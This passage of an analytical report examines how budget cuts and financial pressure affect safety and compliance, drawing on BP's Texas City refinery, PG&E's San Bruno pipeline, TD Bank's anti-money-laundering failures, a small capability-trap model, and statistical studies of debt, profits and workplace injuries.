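Managers had received many warnings. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists a 2002 study that warned of a major incident, a 2003 audit that called the condition of the plant "poor", and a key risk for 2005, "Texas City kills someone". In *BP cost-cutting blamed* (Beard, 2006), the Board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said a survey completed only a few months before the explosion indicated that cost cuts had affected performance, maintenance and safety. These documents are stronger evidence than most of what an inquiry collects, because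 people connected the cuts with danger before the explosion happened.

Yet the refinery had the lowest injury rate in its history, nearly one-third of the industry average, according to the blog post *US Agency Says Cost Cutting, Ignored Warnings Caused BP Explosion* (2006). BP had reduced workplace injuries there by 70%. Its spokesman told Oil & Gas Journal that the lower rates had led the company to believe conditions were improving (*Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*).

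Injury rates mostly reflect personal safety, such as avoiding falls and vehicle accidents, rather than process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials under control inside the equipment. A site can lower its injury rate by teaching people to hold handrails, even if it leaves broken level gauges unrepaired. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reviewed BP's five US refineries and concluded in 2007 that the company had emphasised personal safety but not process safety.

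The low injury rate reassured the managers who made the cuts, and it also helped keep away inspectors who might have questioned those cuts. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, concentrated on sites with high injury rates. It carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

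BP did not accept that the cuts explained the accident, and its own investigation did not identify earlier budget decisions as a critical factor or an immediate cause. A spending order from 1999 is unlikely to have been the immediate cause of an overfilled tower in 2005, so its absence from the immediate causes proves little. Whether it was a critical factor depends on what a better-funded refinery would have done differently. The evidence that the cuts mattered is strongest for the drum, because cost directly blocked its replacement. It is weaker for the trailers, which BP could presumably have put elsewhere for very little money.

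Neither organisation assessed how its savings target would affect safety before imposing it. Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster* (2007) reports this about BP. From April 2000, Britain's civil nuclear sites had to control the safety effects of reorganisation, but the Ministry of Defence did not adopt a similar rule until 2006. EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* reports that the Board wanted OSHA to require oil and chemical companies to evaluate the safety effects of mergers, reorganisations, downsizing and budget cuts. Such a rule would probably help, but only if it covers the overall target, because an organisation could comply by assessing its 900 initiatives one at a time and still miss their combined effect.

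### Drift towards the limit of safe operation

In both cases many people made small decisions that moved the organisation in the same direction. Rasmussen (1997) offers an explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society*. He pictures people at work as free to choose their methods within three limits, set by financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push work away from financial failure, while staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures tend to move everyday practice towards the limit of safe operation.

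This movement can happen without anyone intending it. Conditions vary from day to day, so people keep adjusting how they work, and adjustments that save money or effort are likely to last. If crossing the safety limit has no immediate consequence, nothing in the daily work corrects the trend.

Backup defences can make the drift harder to see. A hazardous plant usually has several, so when one fails, the others still prevent an accident and nobody notices. How close one team is to disaster then depends on what other teams have done to the other defences. In Rasmussen's analysis of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, people in separate departments decided on loading, passenger numbers, timetables and docking. Each was trying to run one part of the business efficiently, and none could see the combined effect. The same could be said of the officials who reorganised the RAF's auditors,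 inspectors and data analysts.

Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could fix this for good, because a campaign counters the pressure to save only while it continues. The RAF's experience fits this fairly well. The Chief Engineer's reviews regularly pushed for airworthiness, and the ministry removed them just as the financial pressure rose. Rasmussen also expected people to use up any extra safety margin designers gave them. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. At Texas City, this would have meant showing managers the state of the gauges and relief equipment alongside the injury rate.

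The theory is easier to illustrate than to test. Rasmussen supports it with court reports on four disasters (Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl). A later paper, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the behaviour he described in a simulation, which shows that the account is coherent but not that real organisations behave this way. The theory may also be impossible to disprove, because an accident after a budget cut looks like drift, and ten years without one can look like drift that has not yet reached the limit. A fair test would need to measure the distance to the limit, for example by counting overdue inspections or failed equipment tests, at many sites before anyone knows which will have an accident.

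### The capability trap in numbers

Repenning and Sterman modelled a cycle, known as the capability trap, in which a cut in maintenance brings benefits during the grace period and later leads to further cuts. *The Capability Trap* applies the idea beyond manufacturing, for instance to US health care.

A small invented model shows the timing. Let C stand for the capability of an organisation, meaning the condition of its equipment and the skill of its people, and let s be the share of working time spent on prevention. Capability loses 5% of its value each period through wear and staff turnover, and gains 0.25s through prevention:

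next C = 0.95C + 0.25s

Output is C(1 − s), where C is capability and s is the share of time not spent on production. At C = 1 and s = 0.2, capability gains and loses the same amount, 0.05, so it holds steady and output is 0.80. In period 0, a manager cuts s to 0.1 and leaves it there.

| Period | Capability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.878 |
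| 3 | 0.929 | 0.836 |
| 5 | 0.887 | 0.798 |
| 10 | 0.799 | 0.719 |
| 20 | 0.679 | 0.611 |
| Long run | 0.500 | 0.450 |

Output immediately rises by an eighth and stays above its old level for five periods. Until period 11, total output since the cut is higher than it would have been without the cut. If a period is a quarter of a year, a manager on a two-year posting could leave with an excellent record.

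Output first falls below 0.80 in period 5. Restoring s to 0.2 then would immediately lower output to 0.71, and ten periods later it would still be only about 0.75. Cutting s again, to 0.05, looks better in the short term because it would raise output to 0.84, but output would stay above 0.80 for only two periods and its long-run level would be about 0.24.

These results depend on the assumptions that equipment wears at the same rate however heavily it is used, and that every hour of prevention does as much good as the last. A fleet that flies more would probably wear faster. With these figures, long-run output is 5s(1 − s), which is highest when half of all time goes on prevention. An organisation at s = 0.2 was already doing too little prevention, so any permanent cut would lower its long-run output. One that started at 0.6 could raise its long-run output by cutting to 0.5. The model therefore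 cannot show whether a real budget contains waste, and some budgets do. In 1998 the ministry was running three separate storage organisations and supply chains, and merging them saved a good deal of money.

In the model, lost capability reduces output, which gives managers a warning, though a late one. But neglecting safety work often has no visible effect on output. Suppose instead that capability affects only the chance of a rare accident, and that output is the share of time spent on production. Output would then rise from 0.80 to 0.90 and stay there, while capability eventually fell by half. By period 5, direct tests of the equipment and staff would show an 11% drop in capability, but the production figures would show only the gain.

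## Required spending that regulated companies held down or redirected

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, had approved budgets against which its spending could be measured, because the state decides how much it may charge customers for work on its pipelines. No regulator had set a safety budget for the Texas City refinery or the Royal Air Force, so cuts there could not be measured in the same way. TD Bank had a legal duty to watch for money laundering, but its executives kept costs flat for years while the bank grew, and the bank pleaded guilty. Its case concerns crime control rather than safety, but it offers unusually direct evidence about a compliance budget.

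### How a utility can collect money for safety and spend it elsewhere

In *Safety-Related Spending Accountability Report for Pacific Gas and Electric* (2016), the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) describes how it sets what utilities may charge. Every three years, a large utility asks for money in a general rate case, using plans it made at least two years before it will spend the money. Other parties contest the items they think unnecessary. The CPUC then decides which programmes to approve and at what cost, and customers pay for them in their bills.

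After that, the utility may move the money between programmes. The CPUC requires any change to be reasonable and looks critically at a utility that asks again for money for work it has put off. The freedom to move money lets a utility pay for necessary work it did not forecast. In 2024, for example, PG&E had to replace a water pipe and repair dams, some of them because of landslide damage, and its forecast had included none of this work.

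Underspending affects profit differently for expenses and capital. For expenses, such as inspections and leak surveys, customers pay the authorised amount in the same year, and the utility earns no return on it. If the utility spends less, shareholders can keep the difference. For capital, such as new pipe, the utility recovers the cost over many years and earns a return on it, so underspending raises profit in the short term but lowers it in the long term. Utilities should therefore be most tempted to underspend on routine inspection and maintenance.

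For some programmes, the CPUC uses a balancing account to track the difference between actual and authorised spending. The company later charges or refunds customers for that difference, so its shareholders gain little or nothing from underspending.

### The audit after San Bruno

On 9 September 2010 a 30-inch PG&E gas pipeline burst in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Regarding Alleged Violations by Pacific Gas and Electric* (Wetzell, 2015), written by the judge who heard the case, proposed finding that PG&E had committed 32 violations, many lasting for years. California law had long required utilities to keep their equipment safe, but it did not specify how much they had to spend on doing so.

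The CPUC's safety staff hired Overland Consulting to compare PG&E's spending on gas transmission and storage with the amounts the CPUC had authorised. The audit's manager defended and revised its results in Harpster (2012), *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster*, which also gives the opposing figures of PG&E's expert, Matthew O'Loughlin.

| 1997 to 2010 | Authorised (Overland) | Spent (Overland) | Gap (Overland) | Gap (PG&E's expert) |
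|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance | $1,021.0 million | $981.1 million | $39.9 million under | $19 million over |
| Capital | $1,733.1 million | $1,616.5 million | $116.7 million under | $262 million over |

According to Overland's figures, PG&E spent about 4% less than authorised on operations and maintenance and 7% less on capital. It underspent on operations and maintenance in 12 of the 14 years, including every year from 2002. Capital spending varied more, from $57.4 million over the authorised sum in 2002 to $49.7 million, or a fifth, under it in 2009. A second Overland audit covered the smaller pipes that serve homes and businesses, and found that PG&E had left $50 million unspent between 1999 and 2010. PG&E disputed some of the second audit's findings, according to Insurance Journal (2013).

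The two experts differ by about $379 million on capital, mostly because they disagree about how much the CPUC had authorised. PG&E spent about $610 million on capital from 2008 to 2010. Overland put the authorised sum for those years at $662 million, while O'Loughlin's figures imply about $335 million. The CPUC had approved some of the earlier rates through a settlement, and Overland had to infer from working papers how much capital spending the settlement covered. Since the two experts interpreted the same decisions so differently, a manager at the time could hardly have treated the authorised sum as a firm limit.

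Overland's version seems more reliable. O'Loughlin's total for operations and maintenance included $22 million that PG&E spent responding to the explosion, and without it the $19 million overspend he calculated disappears. Harpster also accepted several of O'Loughlin's corrections, which widened the capital gap from $95.4 million to $116.7 million. However, Overland was working for the staff prosecuting PG&E. The consultancy Brattle still maintains in *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* that spending equalled or exceeded the authorised amounts.

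Both experts agreed that the business was very profitable. Overland calculated that from 1999 to 2010 PG&E collected $435 million more than it needed to earn its authorised return. Only $43 million of this came directly from underspending on operations and maintenance, while more than half came from revenue above the forecast. PG&E could therefore have closed the spending gap and still earned more than its authorised return.

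### What the money might have bought

The pipe PG&E installed at San Bruno in 1956 had a visibly faulty weld. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates (2013), which represented customers in the case, argued in its brief that an adequate inspection programme would have found the fault. PG&E had assessed the line with a method designed to detect external corrosion, rather than with in-line inspection, which sends an instrument through the pipe. According to the brief, PG&E often chose the corrosion method over its own engineers' objections because it was much cheaper, and later admitted that in-line inspection would have revealed the defects.

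Federal rules allowed either method, so PG&E could truthfully report that it had assessed the pipeline. State and federal audits of its inspection programme had found no violations, but a PG&E witness agreed that the state's auditors "look at paper" and do not dig up pipes. The Division also objected that PG&E had dropped a programme to replace 15 miles of pipe a year in favour of one based on risk. The new programme replaced 25 miles in 11 years, compared with the 165 miles that the old rate would have replaced.

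The Division was a party to the case and wanted shareholders to pay, so its account of PG&E's motives needs some caution. PG&E answered that its only mistake was the installation in 1956, and that no reasonable operator would have found the fault afterwards. The second claim is hard to accept if PG&E's own admission about in-line inspection is accurate. But the audited spending gap does not show that money caused the explosion, because PG&E could have spent every authorised dollar on other pipes, or on the same corrosion surveys, and left the weld in place. PG&E's choice of inspection method is stronger evidence that saving money mattered.

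### What the spending reports show

Utility Dive reported that, in a later decision on PG&E's gas rates, the CPUC said it would make sure PG&E allocated the money as ordered. CPUC staff also began comparing authorised and actual safety spending across the company. Their first report, in 2016, found that PG&E had spent 8% less than authorised in 2014 and 7% more in 2015. Over the two years it underspent by 1%, or by 3% after the staff excluded spending that PG&E could recover from customers later.

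Within the total, spending in some categories differed greatly from the authorised amounts. PG&E spent 38% less than authorised on replacing gas distribution pipes in 2014 and 10% less in 2015, a shortfall of about $143 million. It attributed this to its decision to replace leaking service lines, which run to individual buildings, instead of repairing them. Spending in that category exceeded its budget by about $90 million, which accounts for much of the shortfall but not all of it. PG&E also spent less than half of the amount authorised for gas mapping, which the CPUC had called a priority.

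A 2019 decision, which PG&E's *2025 Safety Performance Metrics Report* cites, required utilities to report their own spending and explain large departures from the authorised sums. For example, they must explain any expense programme that is more than $10 million above or below the authorised amount, and any programme that completes 20% more or less work than planned. The CPUC's staff assessed the latest of these reports in *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025). PG&E spent $15.8 billion in 2024, 15.4% more than authorised, but it spent far less than budgeted on some programmes.

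| Programme, 2024 | Authorised | Spent | PG&E's main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing worn overhead power lines | $46.9 million | $4.9 million | It moved money to more urgent work |
| Emergency preparedness | $196.5 million | $41.1 million | It recorded much of the work under new codes |
| Replacing worn overhead equipment | $144.9 million | $252.2 million | Labour cost more than forecast |
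| Protecting gas pipes from excess pressure | None | $22.0 million | It considered the risk too high to leave |

The figures for emergency preparedness mostly reflect a change in accounting, so they are less alarming than they look. The last row is a good argument for flexibility, because PG&E found money elsewhere after the CPUC refused further funding. The CPUC did not think the benefits justified the cost. Delays over permits and planned outages can also push spending into another year, and a utility does nothing wrong if it does the same work for less.

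The overhead lines are a more worrying case. PG&E first told the CPUC's staff that it had moved the money to strengthening other lines, then said it had gone to emergency replacements, extra capacity and new poles. It did not say how much went to each, and declined to estimate when it would finish the postponed work. The Public Advocates Office, which represents customers, calculated that PG&E underspent on this programme by $101 million from 2020 to 2024. In 2024, PG&E overspent by about $220 million on emergency repairs, which include replacing failed lines. This looks like Repenning and Sterman's capability trap, with emergency repairs using money meant for planned replacement. Storms and higher wages probably also account for some of the overspending.

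A company may exceed a programme's budget and still complete less work than planned. PG&E spent 74% more than authorised on replacing overhead equipment, but each unit cost an average of $14,149 rather than the budgeted $7,415. If those averages hold across the programme, PG&E made about 9% fewer replacements than planned. Spending reports therefore need to include the amount of work completed, which PG&E did not supply for several parts of its business.

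PG&E's gas transmission and storage business, which is responsible for the San Bruno pipeline, spent 27% less than authorised on operations and maintenance in 2024. Nearly half of what it spent went through a balancing account for pipeline inspection and repair, so shareholders should have gained little from any underspending on that work. The overall figure can't show whether PG&E found savings, postponed work or recorded it elsewhere.

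The reports also depend on PG&E's own data. The CPUC's staff found errors in several tables, which PG&E corrected, and noted that PG&E had given a completion status only for programmes with large underspends. Ava Community Energy's *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) says that the CPUC does not regularly audit whether utilities spent the money as authorised, although legislation requires it to. Ava is a local electricity supplier that itself disputes PG&E's rates, but an audit would be sensible because PG&E staff have falsified records of how promptly they located and marked underground pipes.

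### TD Bank's flat budget

The US Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to run programmes that detect money laundering and report suspicious activity. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to break this law and to launder money. According to the IRS announcement, *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), senior executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", which meant the bank's budget could not rise from one year to the next even though its profits and its exposure to crime were growing.

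The rule covered the bank's costs in general, much as the Ministry of Defence's savings goal covered every kind of work. A Justice Department official said it restricted spending on the programme against money laundering, according to Legal Newsline's *TD Bank pleads guilty in $1.8B resolution over money laundering violations* (2024). Prosecutors gave no dollar figure for that programme in the announcement, but they described what it failed to do:

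- The bank postponed and cancelled projects that the programme needed.
- It added no new rules for spotting suspicious transactions from at least 2014 until late 2022, and introduced services such as Zelle, a system for sending money between individuals, without making sure it could monitor them properly.
- From January 2018 to April 2024 it did not monitor 92% of its transactions by value, about $18.3 trillion.

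Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. This is about $1 for every $27,000 of the $18.3 trillion that went unmonitored, so nearly all of the unmonitored money may have been legitimate. But the $670 million includes only what investigators found, and the bank would struggle to estimate the rest because it did not monitor those transactions. One network gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards, and five employees conspired with another network.

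The announcement describes a programme that "appeared adequate on paper". The bank had policies, staff and a monitoring system, so it could truthfully have said that it had a programme. Its regulators and its own auditors examined the programme more closely and repeatedly raised concerns over the decade.

### Why a programme can shrink without a cut

Requiring a programme to exist does not fix its size. Suppose a bank's transactions grow by 8% a year and the cost of checking each one rises by 3%. If the budget stays flat, after nine years the bank can afford only 38% as much checking per transaction as it could at the start. The annual budget figures would not show this decline.

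Laws often try to prevent underspending by requiring a programme to be adequate or appropriate to the size of the business. TD Bank had such a duty, and prosecutors relied on it. But someone has to judge what is adequate, and that judgement may come years later. A rule that fixes the amount of work leaves less to judgement. For instance, federal regulations require pipeline operators to inspect exposed pipes for corrosion at least every three years, so an operator with twice as much exposed pipe has twice as much to inspect. Such a rule still doesn't guarantee the quality of each inspection, and it suits familiar hazards better than new ones. Completing a fixed number of checks would not have shown TD Bank which new payment methods criminals were about to use.

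### Whether penalties came soon enough

In 2015 the CPUC ordered PG&E's shareholders to pay $1.6 billion, made up of $850 million for pipeline safety work, $400 million in customer credits, a $300 million fine and about $50 million for other remedies (Public Utilities Fortnightly, *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations*). Two judges had proposed a total of $1.4 billion, including a $950 million fine (Yip-Kikugawa and Wetzell, 2015, *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision of ALJ Yip-Kikugawa and ALJ Wetzell*). The CPUC's president cut the fine to $300 million and put more money into pipelines (Picker, 2015, *Decision Different of President Picker*).

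The penalty was about ten times the underspending that Overland found, so in hindsight PG&E would have done far better to spend the money. The choice was less clear beforehand. Overland's gap averages about $11 million a year, and the penalty came nearly five years after the explosion. If a company discounts future money at 8% a year, a $1.6 billion penalty due in five years is equivalent to about $1.1 billion today. On that narrow calculation, holding back $11 million a year saves money on average unless it raises the yearly chance of such a disaster by more than about one percentage point. Lawsuits, lost business and the return that a utility forgoes on capital it doesn't invest would all make underspending less attractive. But even at a 1% yearly risk, a manager who stays only a few years would probably leave before any disaster.

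The size of the penalty was also hard to predict. Since 1994 the law had allowed fines of $500 to $20,000 a day for each violation, so one violation lasting a year could bring a fine of $182,500 to $7.3 million. The total depended on how many violations the CPUC would count and how far back it would go.

TD Bank's penalty took even longer. The failures it pleaded guilty to began in January 2014, more than ten years before it paid. It owed about $3.09 billion in total, including $1.887 billion to the Justice Department, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2024). Over that decade, the bank kept the budget flat despite repeated warnings from regulators. It began to change its monitoring after late 2022, before it pleaded guilty, perhaps partly because of the investigation.

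These penalties came too late to change the original decisions, but they could still influence other companies. Prosecutors clearly hoped they would, and the judges in the San Bruno case wrote that they wanted to send a strong message to all pipeline operators. Showing such an effect would require evidence that other banks and utilities then spent more or did more of the required work. It is also hard to tell how the penalty affected PG&E itself. On the day of the decision, its chairman, Tony Earley, said that the lessons of the explosion were motivating the company to become the safest in the country (ABC30, *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion for deadly gas pipeline blast*), but a company would be unlikely to credit the fine.

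TD Bank also faces a cap on its assets and limits on its expansion, according to White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea by a Major Financial Institution*. These restrictions may deter better than an equally costly fine, because the executives had put growth first. If a regulator imposed such a limit when auditors first reported that a programme had fallen behind, the executives responsible would probably still be in their jobs. A balancing account works on a similar timescale for a utility. It takes away the gain from underspending within a few years, without needing a disaster to trigger it, but it also reduces the reward for doing the same work more cheaply.

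## What statistical studies find about financial pressure and safety

Economists have tried to measure how often tight budgets make firms less safe, which accident inquiries and prosecutions cannot show. They compare large numbers of firms, most of which never had a disaster, and generally find that workers at firms short of money get hurt somewhat more often. But injuries can also rise when business is booming, and they fell at companies that investment funds had bought with large amounts of borrowed money. Most of these studies count injuries or accidents rather than tracking whether a mandated safety programme kept its staff and budget.

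### Debt and injuries

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) combined the accounts of 2,251 listed US companies with injury records from about 25,000 of their workplaces between 2002 and 2009. The records come from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey and mostly cover injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid or keep someone from their normal work. The average was 41.3 injuries per 1,000 workers a year.

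Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. For a company with average debt, that is a rise from 23% of assets to about 45%. At the average injury rate, the increase amounts to about 2.3 extra injuries per 1,000 workers, or about 39 a year at a company with 17,000 employees. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%, or a little under one per 1,000 workers. These effects are modest, but Cohn and Wardlaw note that they are larger than the estimated effect of an OSHA inspection that ends in a penalty.

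Something other than debt may explain why indebted firms have more injuries. Heavy machinery is dangerous and also makes good collateral, so firms that own a lot of it may both borrow more and injure more people. Fast-growing firms use up cash and employ many beginners, who may be more likely to get hurt. Injuries also cost money, so they may add to a firm's debt. A bad manager may both run up debts and neglect safety.

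Cohn and Wardlaw partly addressed this by comparing each workplace with itself in other years, which removes the effect of anything permanent, such as the type of machinery or a chronically poor manager. Injuries were still linked to debt. They were also related to debt from the previous two years but not to future debt, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the borrowing. But the link between injuries and a company's cash, which had appeared between different workplaces, disappeared in this comparison. A manager who gets worse over time could also still increase both debt and injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating these results as strong evidence of cause and effect.

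### Separating financial pressure from bad management

A natural experiment is a better test. It compares firms whose finances changed because of an event outside their managers' control with similar firms that the event did not affect. Suppose that injuries fall from 45 to 41 per 1,000 workers at plants whose owners receive a windfall, and from 44 to 42 at matching plants whose owners do not. The fall at the matching plants suggests that injuries would have fallen by two anyway, so the windfall accounts for the other two. Bad managers do not bias the comparison if they are about equally common in both groups and do not get worse faster in one.

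Cohn and Wardlaw studied three such events. The table converts their estimates into injuries per 1,000 workers at the average injury rate.

| Event | Workplaces affected | Change in yearly injuries per 1,000 workers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax holiday that let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35% | Those whose owners had foreign profits | About 1.0 fewer | In one version that matched plants within the same industry, the estimate could have been due to chance |
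| The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 | Those whose owners had a lot of debt to repay within a year | About 1.2 more | These plants differed from the others, and their injury rates were already on a different trend |
| Swings in the oil price from 2002 to 2009 | Plants outside the oil business whose owners also produced oil | About 0.9 fewer for each doubling of the price | Only 150 workplaces, belonging to 19 firms |

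Cohn and Wardlaw also scaled these results to a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, which would change injuries by 8.4 to 11.9%, or roughly 3.5 to 4.9 per 1,000 workers. But one standard deviation is 14.6% of a company's assets, more than the average company's annual cash flow (10.2% of assets). The effect of an ordinary bad year is probably closer to the figures in the table.

Each of the three experiments is fairly weak on its own, but all three found effects in the same direction, and whether one event affected a firm had almost no connection with whether the other two did. A hidden flaw would have had to bias the results in that direction three times. A shortage of money therefore probably causes some injuries, though the size of the effect is much less certain.

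Cohn and Wardlaw also estimate, with many assumptions, that an injury costs a firm about $99,000, including lost production and the higher wages workers want for dangerous jobs. At that rate, 2.3 extra injuries per 1,000 workers would cost about $230 per worker each year. Some of the safety work that indebted firms cut would probably have paid for itself, but a firm that needs cash this year may turn down an investment that takes five years to pay back.

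### Airline profits and profit forecasts

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared profits and accidents at 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher, it had about 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

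That basic estimate was imprecise, but the relationship became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own average. This counts against the idea that some airlines have managers who are good at both making money and preventing accidents. She found the effect mainly in smaller airlines, with no clear link for the largest. Because accidents are rare, at 1.3 per airline per year in her data, she could not rule out that the effect was the same for airlines of all sizes. Airlines then also operated under different rules and with older technology.

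A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10% that an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, in either direction, the chance of an accident fell by 7%. This conflicts with Rose, who would expect the most accidents at airlines that are doing very badly. One possible explanation is that small savings on safety are most tempting when they could be just enough to bring an airline up to its target, while an airline that is sure to miss has less to gain from them.

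Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found something similar across many industries. In OSHA's workplace injury data, companies that met or just beat stock analysts' earnings forecasts had more injuries than companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Ozel put the difference at 10 to 15% in *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (2017). At the average rate in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample, this would be about four to six injuries per 1,000 workers. Investors can react severely when a company misses a forecast. eBay's share price, for example, fell by 22% after it missed by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

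The companies that missed their forecasts did not have the worst injury records, which suggests that a lack of money was not the whole explanation. Caskey and Ozel also found that the extra injuries at companies just above their forecasts went along with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, both of which a manager would be likely to use to reach a year-end target. But this was not a natural experiment, because managers partly determine whether their companies end up just above the forecast. A company with a rush of late orders might push its staff harder and just reach its forecast without anyone deciding to spend less on safety.

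### Injuries when prices are high

Strong demand can put pressure on safety, as can a shortage of money. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied US metal mines using changes in world metal prices as a natural experiment, since those changes have little to do with how well any one American mine is run. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules both increased substantially.

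A higher metal price brings a mine more cash, which should improve safety, but it also means that stopping a machine for repair or taking a crew off the job for training costs more in lost sales. Charles and colleagues separated the two effects by looking at changes that raised only a mine's cash flow, and in those cases injuries fell. When metal prices rose, however, the incentive to keep producing usually outweighed this benefit. These results fit Cohn and Wardlaw's oil experiment, in which a high oil price gave the owner more cash without raising demand for its other plants' products.

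Metal mining has unusually volatile prices, so the balance may be different elsewhere. A boom could also cause injuries by bringing in inexperienced workers, even if the mine did as much safety work as before, but the increase in rule-breaking suggests that inexperience is not the only cause. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found a similar trade-off in American coal mining. Safety got worse at mines that came under the ownership of listed companies, mainly at those where productivity increased most.

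These results make it harder to rely on good years to repair the damage of bad ones. A mine that postpones training for lack of money may postpone it again when prices recover because it is too busy. Managers in the capability trap also divert both time and money from prevention.

### Buyouts and nuclear plants

Private-equity funds buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them later at a profit. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell after such purchases, although the evidence about debt suggests they should rise. They studied listed US companies that funds bought between 1997 and 2007, and matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after it, yearly injuries fell by 7.4 to 10 per 1,000 workers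 compared with the matched workplaces. This is 11 to 15% of the earlier rate of 66.9, and several times as large as the effect of debt that Cohn and Wardlaw had estimated.

The decline appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. That timing roughly fits what we would expect if new owners changed how people worked and the changes took time to have an effect. The workplaces had not been unusually dangerous beforehand, so the decline was probably not just a return to normal after a bad period. Job losses were concentrated at the safer sites, so the new owners did not improve the averages by closing the most dangerous ones.

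Executives told the researchers that the new owners had focused on the main business and collected more information at every level, sometimes including information about safety. They also described small workflow changes that reduced how often people handled things. These changes save labour, and they also prevent injuries because overexertion and contact with objects are among the main causes of workplace injuries.

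The improvement was smaller when the buyout left the company with more debt, which is consistent with the earlier findings. Debt still seems to have done some harm, but other changes more than made up for it. The improvement was larger at companies that many analysts had followed and whose investors traded often. This suggests that some companies became safer because they no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts, though Cohn and colleagues call this conclusion speculative. In an earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) reported no similar improvement at companies that were already private when the funds bought them.

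The main weakness is that funds choose which companies to buy. A fund may prefer companies with waste and poor supervision that it knows how to fix, so the same change of ownership at a well-run company might leave safety unchanged or make it worse.

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that had to compete on price. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with those that stayed with price-regulated utilities. It found that safety improved after the sales, although many people had feared that the new owners would neglect it. There were fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and workers received less radiation. The new owners also produced considerably more electricity.

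Hausman suggests that the cost of shutdowns explains this. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner who sells at the market price makes a large profit every day it operates and loses a great deal if a safety problem closes it for weeks. A regulated utility had less to lose because it could recover its costs from customers.

The size of the improvement is in doubt. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) reanalysed unplanned reactor shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. They found that the sales had a much smaller effect, and when they left out 2008 and 2009, it could easily have been due to chance. Hausman published a short comment on their work in the same journal. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their result does not show that the sales made reactors more dangerous. The safest reading is that competition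 did no measurable harm and may have helped a little.

### How far injury records can be trusted

Most of these researchers use injury logs written by employers. A firm under pressure may record fewer of its injuries, perhaps because managers want a good figure or because workers are afraid of losing their jobs. For example, if pressure raised the true rate from 50 to 55 injuries per 1,000 workers but the share recorded fell from 80% to 70%, the recorded rate would fall from 40 to 38.5. A real increase of 10% would look like a decrease of about 4%.

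If firms under financial pressure hide injuries, then Cohn and Wardlaw, and Caskey and Ozel, have probably underestimated the harm, because they found more injuries at these firms even with some hidden. But the improvement after buyouts could be partly due to underreporting, since new owners concerned about the resale price might discourage workers from reporting injuries.

To check whether the fall in reported injuries after buyouts was real, Cohn and colleagues used the results of unannounced OSHA inspections, which the company does not write. Before a buyout, inspectors found a serious violation at 33% of the workplaces they visited. Afterwards, the chance of one fell by 22 to 29% compared with similar workplaces, to roughly one visit in four. In the 2018 draft, they also found that reported injuries did not fall more where the company cut more jobs, as they might have if frightened workers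 had stopped reporting them. These checks make it likely that most of the improvement was real.

Inspection records also have limits as a measure of safety. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe that found fewer OSHA violations at firms with more debt, the opposite of what the injury records suggest. The sample was small, and Filer and Golbe did not compare each workplace with itself over time. But Cohn and Wardlaw point out that a firm may save money in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. If so, a firm could keep a clean inspection record while becoming more dangerous.

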